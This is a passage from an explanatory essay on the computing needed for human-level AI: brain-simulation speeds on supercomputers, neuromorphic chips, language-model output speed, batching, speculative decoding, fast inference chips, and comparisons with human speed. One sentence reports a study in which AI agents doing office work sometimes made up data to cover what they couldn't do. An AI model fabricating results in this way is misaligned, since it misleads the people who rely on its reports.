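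Still, V4-Pro isn't a human-equivalent mind, so we can't tell from its size how much memory one would need. Some abilities the models lack, such as learning continuously from experience, may take a lot of spare storage, as Byrnes came to suspect. Capacity also seems to matter in current models, since V4-Flash has less factual knowledge than V4-Pro, and longer reasoning doesn't make up the difference. The most capable systems, whose sizes are undisclosed, could have well over a trillion parameters.

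Besides the weights, a machine must store a record of the text the model is working on, which grows with every token. Copies of the same model can share one set of weights, but each needs its own record. An assistant that kept months of work in its record would need much more memory than one that started afresh with each task.

Even with generous allowances, this kind of AI needs much less hardware than the synapse-based estimate implies. A single Vera Rubin rack has enough fast memory for 20 trillion one-byte parameters, 12 times as many as V4-Pro has, with nearly a terabyte left over for the model's working record. Only a design that models the brain synapse by synapse is certain to need more.

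## Brain simulations on supercomputers and their speed

Several groups have simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain. None of these networks can think, but they provide measurements of how fast a design that works synapse by synapse can run. Of the whole-brain simulations at this scale with published speeds, the fastest took 65 seconds to compute one second of activity. Most of the delay comes from moving data.

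### One step of a simulation

Most large simulations use *point neurons*, which give the whole cell a single voltage and ignore the shape of its branches. In the most common kind, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the voltage V obeys this equation:

C × dV/dt = −g × (V − E) + I

E is the resting voltage and I is the current arriving through synapses. The constant g sets how easily charge leaks out of the cell, and C is the amount of charge needed to raise its voltage by one unit. The leak pulls the voltage back towards rest while incoming current pushes it away. When the voltage V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets.

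A computer follows this equation in small steps, usually of 1 or 0.1 milliseconds. Each step has three parts:

1. **Update.** The program calculates every neuron's new voltage and notes which neurons have fired.
2. **Deliver.** For each neuron that fired, it looks up the outgoing synapses and adds their strengths to the inputs of the neurons they lead to. Many of those are on other chips, so the chips have to send each other lists of spikes. Real spikes take time to travel, so each connection also has a delay.
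3. **Advance.** The clock moves forward by one step.

To run in real time, a simulation with one-millisecond steps must compute 1,000 steps per second, so each step can take at most a millisecond. With 0.1-millisecond steps, the limit is 0.1 milliseconds. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs in China. Each one-millisecond step took about 65 milliseconds to compute, so the simulation ran about 65 times slower than real time.

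### Where the time goes

Very little of that time goes on arithmetic. Each of Lu's GPUs could do about 9 trillion operations per second, but even the most arithmetic-heavy part of the program reached only 0.15 trillion, less than 2 per cent of that. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 two-processor nodes of LineShine, the world's fastest supercomputer. The program sustained only 24 petaFLOP/s, about 1 per cent of those nodes' theoretical maximum.

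Memory access is one reason these simulations run slowly. A neuron's outgoing synapses may sit side by side in memory, but the neurons they lead to are scattered, and the program does only one small calculation with each piece of data it fetches. Processor cores can also delay each other. If two cores add input to the same neuron at once, one addition may be lost, so many programs make one core wait. Feng and colleagues avoided this wait by assigning each neuron to a single core and letting only that core change it.

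The network between the nodes is the other main cause. In the LineShine simulation, the average message was 357 bytes long, while supercomputer networks are built for messages of several thousand bytes. Sent separately, such short messages would use only about 4 per cent of a link's capacity, so Feng and colleagues bundled messages heading the same way. Because of the brain's own delays, a spike was on average not due for another 76 steps, so they also had spikes cross the network while the processors worked on something else. Together these changes made the program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as with standard communication software.

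Every chip also has to wait for the slowest one before finishing a step. The brain's uneven wiring makes this worse, because some regions have far more outgoing connections than others. Lu and colleagues tried an artificial network in which each small region connected to only two neighbours, and it ran much faster.

Adding chips speeds up a simulation less and less. For a model half the size of the brain, doubling the number of LineShine nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 made the simulation only about one and a half times as fast, because the processors no longer had enough computation to keep them busy while they exchanged data.

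The simulation would run slightly faster if neurons fired less often. Lu's simulation ran 65 times slower than real time when neurons fired seven times a second on average, and 119 times slower at 30 spikes a second. More than four times as many spikes took less than twice as long, so much of the work is evidently repeated at every step, however few neurons fire. Extrapolating from these results suggests that a network with the real brain's firing rate, perhaps one spike per neuron per second or fewer, would still run about 50 times slower than real time.

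### From BlueGene/L to the K computer

IBM ran some of the early brain simulations on the kind of machine Hall had in mind. Lu and colleagues' survey of earlier simulations includes one on a BlueGene/L with 4,096 processors. It simulated 8 million neurons, roughly as many as in a mouse's cortex, ten times slower than real time. The wiring was random, and the neurons fired only once a second. Livermore's BlueGene/L, the fastest computer of 2007, had 32 times as many processors. With perfect scaling, it could have run 256 million such neurons, 0.3 per cent of the number in a human brain, at the same speed. Hall's claim that the hardware existed therefore only makes sense for an AI that works much more efficiently than a simulated brain.

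By 2012 IBM had simulated a network larger than the human brain. *10^14*, by Wong, Preissl and colleagues, describes a simulation of 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses that ran 1,542 times slower than real time on Sequoia, a later Blue Gene machine at Livermore. The network imitated the circuits of TrueNorth, a brain-inspired chip that IBM was developing. It was not a biologically realistic model of the brain, as Engadget's *IBM supercomputer simulates 530 billion neurons and a whole lot of synapses* (2012) pointed out.

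The best-known slowdown factor comes from Japan's K computer. In a run from about 2013, 82,944 of its nodes took 2,481 seconds, or just over 40 minutes, to simulate one second of activity in 1.86 billion neurons. Rounding the factor to 2,400 makes it easy to convert:

1 minute of thought × 2,400 = 2,400 minutes = 40 hours

At that rate, an eight-hour working day would take 800 days.

Software accounts for much of the progress since then. In a later run, the K computer simulated more than three times as many neurons and twice as many synapses on fewer nodes, running 322 times slower than real time. This network connected neurons according to the distance between them, which probably kept more of the messages local.

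Regular wiring helps simulation speed even more, so speed doesn't depend on size alone. The cerebellum consists of the same small circuit repeated many times, and a supercomputer called Shoubu simulated a cerebellum the size of a cat's, with a billion neurons, slightly faster than real time.

### The mouse cortex, JUPITER and LineShine

Point neurons leave out dendrites, which may do some of the brain's computing. In November 2025 Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex that includes dendrites, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. The team based the model on the Allen Institute's databases of brain cell types and connections (University of Electro-Communications, *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations*, 2025).

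Anton Arkhipov, of the Allen Institute team in Seattle, told GeekWire that the model divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments. The simulation took up to 32 seconds to compute each second of activity. He called this speed impressive because simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

The human cortex has about 21 billion neurons, over 2,000 times as many as the mouse's. If each neuron took as much computing as in the mouse simulation, simulating them all in real time would take about 67,000 Fugakus, or 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s. This is close to the 10<sup>22</sup> that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for emulating the brain's electrical behaviour in detail. But the mouse simulation sustained only about 7 of Fugaku's 442 petaFLOP/s. Scaled up to the human cortex, the arithmetic alone comes to 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s,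 so most of the required capacity would be idle while processors wait for data.

Researchers at Jülich in Germany want to simulate the whole human cortex with point neurons on JUPITER, Europe's largest supercomputer. Tangermann reported in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that they had shown it could run a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. In the underlying paper, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, the largest network that Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. They did not build or run the 20-billion-neuron network.

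For bigger networks, they did a dry run in which four GPUs each built the share of the network they would hold if thousands of others held the rest. This showed how much memory each GPU would need and how long construction would take, but no neurons fired, so it didn't measure speed. The JUPITER figure is extrapolated from these results and shows that the network should fit in memory. Golosio and colleagues did measure the speed of a much smaller model, which covered 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex. It ran 15 times slower than real time on 32 older GPUs.

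Feng's team has since run a network with as many synapses as the one planned for JUPITER and four times as many neurons. The LineShine simulation took a little under 50 minutes of computation, plus some time waiting for messages. The team doesn't report how much brain activity the program simulated in that time, so its slowdown factor can't be calculated.

The table lists the main runs. The figures for the first, third, fourth and fifth rows come from the survey by Lu and colleagues.

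| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Level of detail | Machine | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse-sized cortex | 8 million | 50 billion | Simple neurons, random wiring | BlueGene/L, 4,096 processors | 10 |
| TrueNorth network, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Abstract neurons of a chip design | Sequoia | 1,542 |
| K computer, about 2013 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | Point neurons | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 2,481 |
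| K computer, later run | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | Point neurons, wired by distance | K computer, 63,504 nodes | 322 |
| Cat-sized cerebellum, 2019 | 1 billion | Not given | Regular, repeated circuit | Shoubu | 0.78 |
| Digital Twin Brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neurons, wiring based on brain scans | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Point neurons at natural density | 32 GPUs | 15 |
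| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments per neuron | Fugaku | 32 |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point neurons, wiring based on brain scans | LineShine | Not stated |

A simulation running 65 times slower than real time couldn't hold a normal conversation, since a reply that takes a person two seconds to think of would take it more than two minutes. But Lu's cluster used older chips with 16 gigabytes of memory each. Eleven of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, with 792 chips instead of 14,012, have slightly more accelerator memory than the cluster and can read it slightly faster. If memory speed were the only limit, about 580 racks could run the same simulation in real time, and Nvidia ships more than that every month. The links between the racks would probably be too slow, judging by what happened when Feng and colleagues added nodes, so the remaining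 gap looks like an engineering problem rather than a shortage of chips.

### Neuromorphic machines

*Neuromorphic* chips are designed to address the data problem. Their layout resembles a network of neurons, with the memory for synapses close to the circuits that use it. The circuits send messages only when a neuron fires.

These chips have simulated only small pieces of brain in real time. Senk (2026) recounts how their designers have been competing to run a 2014 model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of the brain's surface. The model is a good test because it includes every neuron and synapse in the patch, whereas larger models tend to leave out many of the connections. Machines have since run it in real time and faster. Such a patch contains on the order of 100,000 neurons, and the whole human cortex has about 200,000 times as many.

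*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes simulating a complete fruit fly brain, based on its wiring diagram, on Intel's neuromorphic chips. The fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, not many more than the patch of cortex.

Larger machines include Darwin Monkey, which was built at Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab in China and simulates billions of neurons on about as much power as a household uses (Pereira, 2025, *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer*). Jülich is also installing a system called SpiNNaker-2 (EBRAINS, *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite*).

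The most striking claim about speed is that a Peking University chip, which stores data and computes in the same memory array, is up to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, reported that its makers expect it to allow real-time modelling of complex brain structures. The 478 figure is the best case, and the A100 is three generations older than Rubin. A faster chip would also not solve the problem of traffic between chips, which is what slows down the largest simulations.

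### Missing wiring and synaptic strengths

Even if one of these human-sized networks ran in real time, it would not produce a mind. The networks have about as many neurons as a human brain, but their builders don't know how the neurons in any human brain are connected, or how strongly.

Feng and colleagues built the LineShine model from brain scans that divide the brain into about 20,000 small blocks. One kind of scan measures how much grey matter each block contains, which determines how many neurons it gets. Another traces bundles of fibres and gives the odds that a neuron in one block connects to a neuron in another. A typical block of cortex holds nearly 900,000 neurons, and the program chooses each neuron's connections and their strengths at random. The strengths never change, so the network can't learn. Feng and colleagues left learning out because too little is known about how it works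 across the whole brain.

Random wiring also reduces the memory the simulation needs, because a program can recreate a neuron's synapses from the same random seed each time the neuron fires instead of storing them. In a test on a small part of the model, this and a more compact index cut memory use by 78 per cent. This method would not work for a particular person's brain, because experience has shaped the synapses and a computer would have to store each one.

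Lu and colleagues tried to make their model more like a real brain by adjusting it to match a person's brain scans. The model has more than 10 trillion adjustable numbers, far too many to fit one by one, so they fitted averages for whole groups of neurons. The simulated activity had a correlation of more than 0.65 with scans taken while the person judged images. This is a success, but each point in a scan combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a vast number of different wiring patterns would match the scans equally well. Most of those patterns would not contain the person's knowledge or skills.

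Slow simulations also make models harder to fit. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain models, notes that large spiking networks are poorly suited to the repeated runs needed to test different settings or match a model to one person.

Researchers disagree about how much size alone will achieve. According to Tangermann, Markus Diesmann, who leads the JUPITER project, told *New Scientist* that large networks can do "qualitatively different things than small ones". Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex replied that a simulation the size of a brain is still not a simulation of the brain. No run so far contradicts him. The simulations reproduce firing patterns and some features of brain scans, but nobody has shown one solving a problem that a person would find hard.

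### The worm and the fly

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the best test of whether a wiring diagram is enough to simulate a brain. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete diagram of their connections in 1986. Yet 40 years later, still no model behaves like the worm in general. An ordinary laptop can easily simulate 302 point neurons in real time, so computing power can't be the main obstacle.

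Simulating a nervous system from its wiring diagram is difficult because the diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strong most of the connections are. It does not always show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next cell, and it leaves out chemicals that spread through the nervous system and change how its circuits behave.

Recent models reproduce parts of real animals. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* describes BAAIWorm, which joins a detailed model of the worm's circuits for sensing and moving to a simulated body and environment. The body matters because each movement changes what the worm senses next. The same review describes a point-neuron model of the fruit fly's whole brain. It is built from the fly's actual wiring diagram, unlike the human-sized networks, whose connections are random.

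In May 2026 the Allen Institute described a new report, co-written by Arkhipov, on the prospects for brain emulation. The institute called the existing models of nearly all the neurons in the worm and the fly "basic", but the scientists expect full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish within three to eight years. They base this on better data as well as faster computers. Researchers can now record tens of thousands to millions of neurons at once in small animals, about 100 times as many as 25 years ago, and mapping the connections between neurons has become much cheaper.

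The Allen Institute expects a human emulation to be a few decades away and to need an entire data centre. *Fugaku Showcase* (2026), from RIKEN, the Japanese institute that runs the Fugaku supercomputer, gives a similar order of events. It forecasts that simulating a whole mouse brain will be feasible by 2030 and a monkey's by 2040. A human brain would come later and need roughly ten times as much computing power as a monkey's. Both forecasts depend on measurements that nobody has yet made. The Allen Institute expects that even with enough computing power, scientists would have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release.

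## How fast a single AI can think and act

The "literally slow" mind that Vinge imagined running on weak hardware had already appeared in his novella *True Names* (1981), which he cites in the original text of his 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The novella's characters hunt the Mailman, who communicates only in text and takes a long time to answer. The Mailman turns out to be a forgotten government AI that replies late to hide its inability to imitate a human mind in real time.

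At one hundredth of human speed, a day's work takes about a month:

8 hours × 100 = 800 hours ≈ 33 days

For some work, it hardly matters if a mind runs a hundred times slower than a human's. A mathematical problem doesn't change while the mind is thinking about it, and a proof is just as valid a month late. But the mind couldn't keep up with a conversation. It would have to record an hour-long meeting and then spend four days listening to it. It couldn't drive safely either. A human driver who needs one second to react at 100 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres in that time, while the slow mind would travel nearly 3 kilometres before reacting.

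According to Vinge, some participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines believed that the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. With the right program, such a computer would have taken up to 333 days to do eight hours of human work. Others suspected that hardware fell short by a factor of ten billion, in which case the same work would have taken about nine million years.

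Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a person's but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would finish an eight-hour day's work in about three hundredths of a second. He doubted that speed alone would produce a deeper kind of intelligence, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would lead to any human insight.

### Delay, output speed and task time

There are three ways to measure an AI's speed. *Delay* is the time between a request and the start of the answer. *Output speed* is the number of tokens per second in a single stream of text. *Task time* is how long the AI takes to finish a whole job, which also depends on how many tokens it uses.

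The time an AI takes to begin an answer can differ a great deal from the time it takes to complete a task. The *LLM Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and times AI models, gives figures for late 2026. The ten highest-scoring entries with published times took between 36 seconds and five and a half minutes to begin an answer, and between 10 and 42 minutes to complete an average task. Solar Pro 4, a much weaker model from the Korean company Upstage, began answering after 47 seconds, sooner than nine of those ten, but needed more than an hour per task.

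OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, at its low effort setting, was the quickest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, taking 0.6 minutes per task. The firm calculates task time by dividing the number of tokens a model writes by its output speed, so the figure excludes any time the model spends waiting for other software.

Most of the delay comes from reading the input and from thinking. Ma and Patterson point out that long inputs take longer to read, and that reasoning models write many "thought" tokens before the user sees anything. Reading is usually quicker than thinking. On a Rubin chip at peak speed, the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example could read a short novel in 3.5 seconds. If it then thinks for 5,000 tokens at 80 tokens a second, the user waits about another minute.

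### The limit on one stream

Because the chip has to read all the active weights again for every token, its memory bandwidth sets a ceiling on output speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

Suppose a model has 100 gigabytes of active weights, and its chip can read 8 terabytes, or 8,000 gigabytes, per second:

8,000 ÷ 100 = 80 tokens per second

Faster memory would raise this limit, but faster arithmetic would not. A Rubin chip, which reads 22 terabytes a second, could reach 220 tokens a second. Storing each weight in half as many bytes would double the limit.

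Long texts lower a model's maximum speed because, for each new token, the chip must read the model's record of earlier tokens as well as its weights. *Inference economics of language models* gives the example of Mistral Large 2, whose weights take up 244 gigabytes. After 100,000 tokens, the record adds another 36 gigabytes, which cuts the maximum speed by about 13 per cent.

Companies often run models far more slowly than memory bandwidth allows. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, or about 25 gigabytes at four bits each, so the bandwidth of even one Rubin chip would allow almost 900 tokens a second. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports an actual output speed of 78.1 tokens a second for the version released in August 2026. Older chips may explain part of the difference, but communication between chips and sharing chips among users probably matter more.

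### Adding chips

Engineers can get around the memory limit by dividing the weights among several chips, which read their shares at the same time. But the chips have to combine their results about four times in each layer of the network, and they can't start the next step until they have done so. If they could exchange results instantly, eight times as many chips could make a model four times as fast, and engineers could repeat this indefinitely.

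A simplified formula in *Inference economics of language models* adds the time for reading to the time for communication:

time per token = bytes of active weights ÷ (chips × bandwidth) + layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1)

The formula assumes that a message takes one microsecond (a millionth of a second) to pass from one chip to the next. It includes a square root because engineers split each grid of weights along both its rows and its columns, so each exchange involves only the chips along one side of the grid. The table applies the formula to the 100-gigabyte model above, assuming the model has 80 layers.

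| Chips | Reading weights | Communication | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 ms | 0 ms | 80 |
| 4 | 3.1 ms | 0.6 ms | 266 |
| 12 | 1.0 ms | 1.6 ms | 382 |
| 64 | 0.2 ms | 4.5 ms | 214 |
| 400 | 0.03 ms | 12.2 ms | 82 |

The model runs fastest on twelve chips, at nearly five times its speed on one chip. Each extra chip beyond twelve slows it down, and 400 chips are hardly faster than one, so spending more money can't raise the maximum speed.

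Real systems are slower than this, because starting each exchange takes about 7 microseconds and starting each calculation takes about 4. With those delays included, the paper puts the top speed of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, at 122 tokens a second on 48 H100 chips. Doubling memory bandwidth alone would cut the time per token by at most 20 per cent. Groq's chips provide some evidence for this, since they had 24 times the bandwidth of an H100 but in 2024 generated text only two to three times as fast as the best services using Nvidia chips.

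The paper also gives a rule of thumb for models that use all their parameters for every token. Their speed falls with the square root of their size, so a model 100 times as large runs about a tenth as fast. An 8-billion-parameter model ran at about 400 tokens a second on Nvidia's 2024 hardware. If the rule held far beyond the sizes anyone has tested, a model with 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, one for each synapse in the brain, would produce between three and four tokens a second. That is about as fast as a person talks, although the model might also need time to reason before it answered.

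### Sharing chips among users

In the simplest case, batching costs each user no speed at first, because the chip does the extra arithmetic while it reads the weights. The largest batch that fits into the reading time is:

bytes per weight × operations per second ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

This is about 380 users for a Rubin chip with one-byte weights. Beyond that, arithmetic is the bottleneck, so a larger batch makes each user wait longer without lowering the cost per token.

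In practice, larger batches slow a model down well before they reach this size, because the chips must read each user's record separately and each user adds to the messages between chips. With a mixture of experts, larger batches also make the chips read far more weights per step than the number of active parameters suggests. If a model uses one in 32 of its experts for each token, a single user needs about 3 per cent of them. If each user's selection is random and independent, 32 users need 64 per cent of the experts between them, and 100 users need almost all of them.

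*Inference economics of language models* calculates that DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model of this kind, can generate at most 215 tokens a second for a single user, using 14 H100 chips. A more efficient arrangement serves 247 users at once on 54 chips, at 116 tokens a second each. Users lose almost half the speed, but each token takes about one thirty-fifth as much chip time.

Companies have started to let customers pay more for faster output. *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please*, from the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that leading AI companies offer the same model weights in fast, priority, standard and batch versions. Willison (2026) reported in February 2026 on a fast mode for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that cost six times the normal price. Activant Capital's *Speed was a niche now it's strategic* puts the mode's speedup at 2.5 times at launch and about 1.75 times later.

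An early human-level AI might have no other users to share its chips with, but several copies of it could run as a batch, each working on a different problem.

### Drafting with a smaller model

*Speculative decoding* lets a model produce more than one token each time it reads its weights. A smaller, faster model guesses the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in a single pass, as it would when reading a user's text, and keeps those before the first one it rejects. It replaces the rejected token with its own choice, and the process starts again. The rule for accepting guesses ensures that any given text is as likely to be produced as if the large model had written all of it.

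If the large model accepts each guess with probability a, and the small model drafts k tokens at a time, the paper's formula for the average number of tokens per round is:

(1 − a<sup>k</sup>) ÷ (1 − a)

With an acceptance rate of 80 per cent and five guesses per round, each round produces about 3.4 tokens on average. Suppose the large model takes 10 milliseconds per pass and the small one takes 1 millisecond. Five small passes and one large pass then take 15 milliseconds, or about 4.5 milliseconds per token, which is 2.2 times as fast as the large model alone. The paper found acceptance rates of 70 to 90 per cent for pairs of Llama models. It calculates that, at the same cost per token, the method makes a 70-billion-parameter model 66 per cent faster and a 405-billion-parameter model twice as fast.

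The speedup depends on how predictable the text is. A small model can guess the end of a familiar phrase or a line of routine code, but it will guess wrong more often when the large model's text is original.

### Chips built for speed

Cerebras puts memory on the processor itself, and makes room for more of it by building very large processors. Chipmakers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into many chips, but Cerebras uses the whole wafer as a single chip. Its WSE-3 has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of memory. The cores can read that memory at 21,000 terabytes a second, more than 900 times the bandwidth of a Rubin chip.

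In August 2026 OpenAI began offering one of its leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, on these chips to selected customers. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a top speed of 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times as fast as the standard service, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. According to Cerebras (2026), the model is too large for one wafer, so each wafer holds a few consecutive layers and passes only intermediate results to the next. The weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings are the same as in the standard service.

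A WSE-3 could read its entire memory in about two microseconds, but at 750 tokens a second, each token takes about 1,300 microseconds. Reading weights therefore no longer limits the speed. Arithmetic and moving results through the wafers must take up most of the time.

Other models run at similar speeds. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware in a test by Artificial Analysis. This was 6.7 times as fast as the best cloud service using GPUs and 23 times as fast as the median service.

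GPUs can also run faster than most services run them. On 1 October, OpenAI released an Ultrafast version of a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin. It is up to eight times as fast as the standard version, according to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026).

Whole tasks speed up less than text generation does. In tests by Cerebras, the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol finished a sample of legal, financial and engineering tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard version. It answered difficult exam questions, which involve little besides thinking, 6.9 times as fast. If the model wrote 14 times as fast throughout, other work, such as running programs or loading files, took up about 12 per cent of the original time on the professional tasks. Even an infinitely fast model would then finish those tasks less than nine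 times as fast as the standard version.

### Human reading, speech and typing

People read and speak much more slowly than AI can write. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Ordinary speech is about 150 words a minute. At the usual rate of about four tokens to three words, people read roughly five tokens a second and speak roughly three. At 750 tokens a second, GPT-5.6 Sol writes about 34,000 words a minute, over 140 times as fast as people read.

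The advantage is even larger for reading. A Rubin chip could process in 3.5 seconds a 75,000-word novel that takes a person more than five hours to read.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) compared how quickly people produce information through their choices in many activities. A very good typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. The paper found similar rates for activities as different as solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded and playing the video game *StarCraft*. The human senses take in far more information, around a billion bits a second.

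By the same measure, 750 tokens a second is about 2,800 bits a second, or about 280 times the human rate. This ratio doesn't tell us how much faster the model thinks, because most of its tokens may be intermediate steps that nobody reads, and a person can recognise a face or catch a ball without putting anything into words. Nobody knows how many tokens correspond to one second of human thought, and the number probably varies greatly between tasks.

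### AI and people on the same work

Timing both on the same job avoids this problem. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR gave AI agents and human experts the same seven machine learning research engineering problems. The human results came from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. When both sides had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents.

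The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but they made poorer use of extra time. Although models have improved greatly since then, the experiment still shows why output speed is a bad guide to how long a task will take, since a fast agent that keeps trying the wrong approach may never finish.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared AI agents with human professionals on office work such as data analysis, writing and design. The agents took 88 per cent less time, but their work was worse, and they sometimes made up data to cover what they couldn't do. Finding and correcting such errors can use up the time saved.

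In 2025, OpenAI tested models on professional tasks for its GDPval benchmark and estimated that they were roughly 100 times as fast as experts. The estimate included only the time the models spent running, not the time people would need to check the results and fit them into their other work.

Some jobs also include delays that a faster AI can't shorten, such as a twelve-hour chemical reaction or the wait for a colleague's reply. OpenAI expects its fast service to let researchers repeat an experiment several times in a working day instead of leaving it to run overnight. This is possible if the AI's own thinking took up most of the overnight run.

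### Conversation

In conversation, the other person sets the pace. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) reports an average gap of about 0.2 seconds between yes-or-no questions and their answers across ten languages. Preparing even a single word takes a person at least 0.6 seconds, according to *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015), so people must start planning a reply before the other speaker has finished.

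A computer that waits for the end of a sentence has very little time to reply. A message to a distant server and back can take 0.1 seconds, half the usual gap between speakers. Early voice assistants also passed each request through three programs, which transcribed the speech, wrote an answer and read it aloud. OpenAI's version with GPT-4 took 5.4 seconds on average. In 2024 the company replaced it with GPT-4o, a single model that processes sound directly, and reported an average of 0.32 seconds.

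*Moshi* (2024), by Défossez and colleagues at the French laboratory Kyutai, presented a system that listens and speaks at the same time, so it doesn't need to take turns. It processes sound in slices of 0.08 seconds and can respond in about 0.2 seconds, which shows that conversation at human speed is possible on existing hardware. But a model that replies this quickly has almost no time to think first, so it can't use the long reasoning behind the best results in mathematics and programming.

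### Games that don't wait

Researchers can pause a video game while a model thinks and see how much that changes its performance. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tests models this way on ten games from the 1990s. The models see only the screen and a short description of the goals and controls. In the main version, the game keeps running while a model decides, so the enemy it saw may have moved by the time it presses a button. In a "Lite" version, the game pauses until the model acts.

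The best model at the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.48 per cent of the live games and 1.6 per cent of the paused ones. Slowness was a serious handicap, but the model also did badly with unlimited time. These scores are now well out of date as a measure of what models can do.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), by Wen, Ye and colleagues, looked more closely at the conflict between speed and thought, using three simple games: crossing a busy road, steering a growing snake and cooking with a partner. Each game moved on after the model had generated a fixed number of tokens, whether or not it had made a decision. Measuring time in tokens kept the results from depending on how fast the chips were.

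Models that answered at once kept up with the game but planned badly, while those that reasoned at length made good plans for situations that had already changed. The best results came from running two processes together: a slow one that kept reasoning over many moves, and a quick one that acted at every deadline and could read the slow one's unfinished reasoning. The advantage of this combination grew as the games became harder and the time to act became shorter.

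### Robots

Robots need the same division of labour, because a machine that is balancing or holding something must correct its movements many times a second. In *RT-2* (2023), Google DeepMind put a 55-billion-parameter model in direct control of a robot arm. The model could choose only one to three actions a second, which is fast enough to pick up an object from a table but much too slow to catch one.

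*Helix* (2025), a system from the robotics company Figure, controls humanoid robots with two neural networks. A model with 7 billion parameters processes camera images and interprets instructions seven to nine times a second. A network with 80 million parameters turns that model's output into movements, which it updates 200 times a second. Similarly, reflexes in the human spinal cord correct a movement before the brain can respond.

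Such systems can be fast enough to act in the physical world, but the part that meets the tightest deadlines is small. The table shows how many tokens GPT-5.6 Sol could write before various deadlines, not counting the time it needs to read its input.

| Deadline | Time available | Tokens at 54 per second | Tokens at 750 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in a conversation | 0.2 seconds | 11 | 150 |
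| Driver's reaction | 1 second | 54 | 750 |
| One move in a board game | 1 minute | 3,240 | 45,000 |
| Working day | 8 hours | 1.6 million | 21.6 million |

At either speed, the model can write far more in a working day than any person could. In a minute, the faster version can reason at length about a hard problem. In about a second or less, even 750 tokens a second allows only a few paragraphs of reasoning. At that speed, a model that needed 10,000 tokens to decide how to respond to an unfamiliar road emergency would take 13 seconds, while a person would usually brake within one or two.

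## What an hour of human-level AI costs

Companies rent out accelerators by the hour, so anyone who knows how many chips a mind needs can work out what it costs to run:

cost per hour = number of chips × price per chip-hour ÷ number of streams served at once

A stream is one copy of the AI working on one job. The rent covers the chip, electricity, cooling and the owner's profit.

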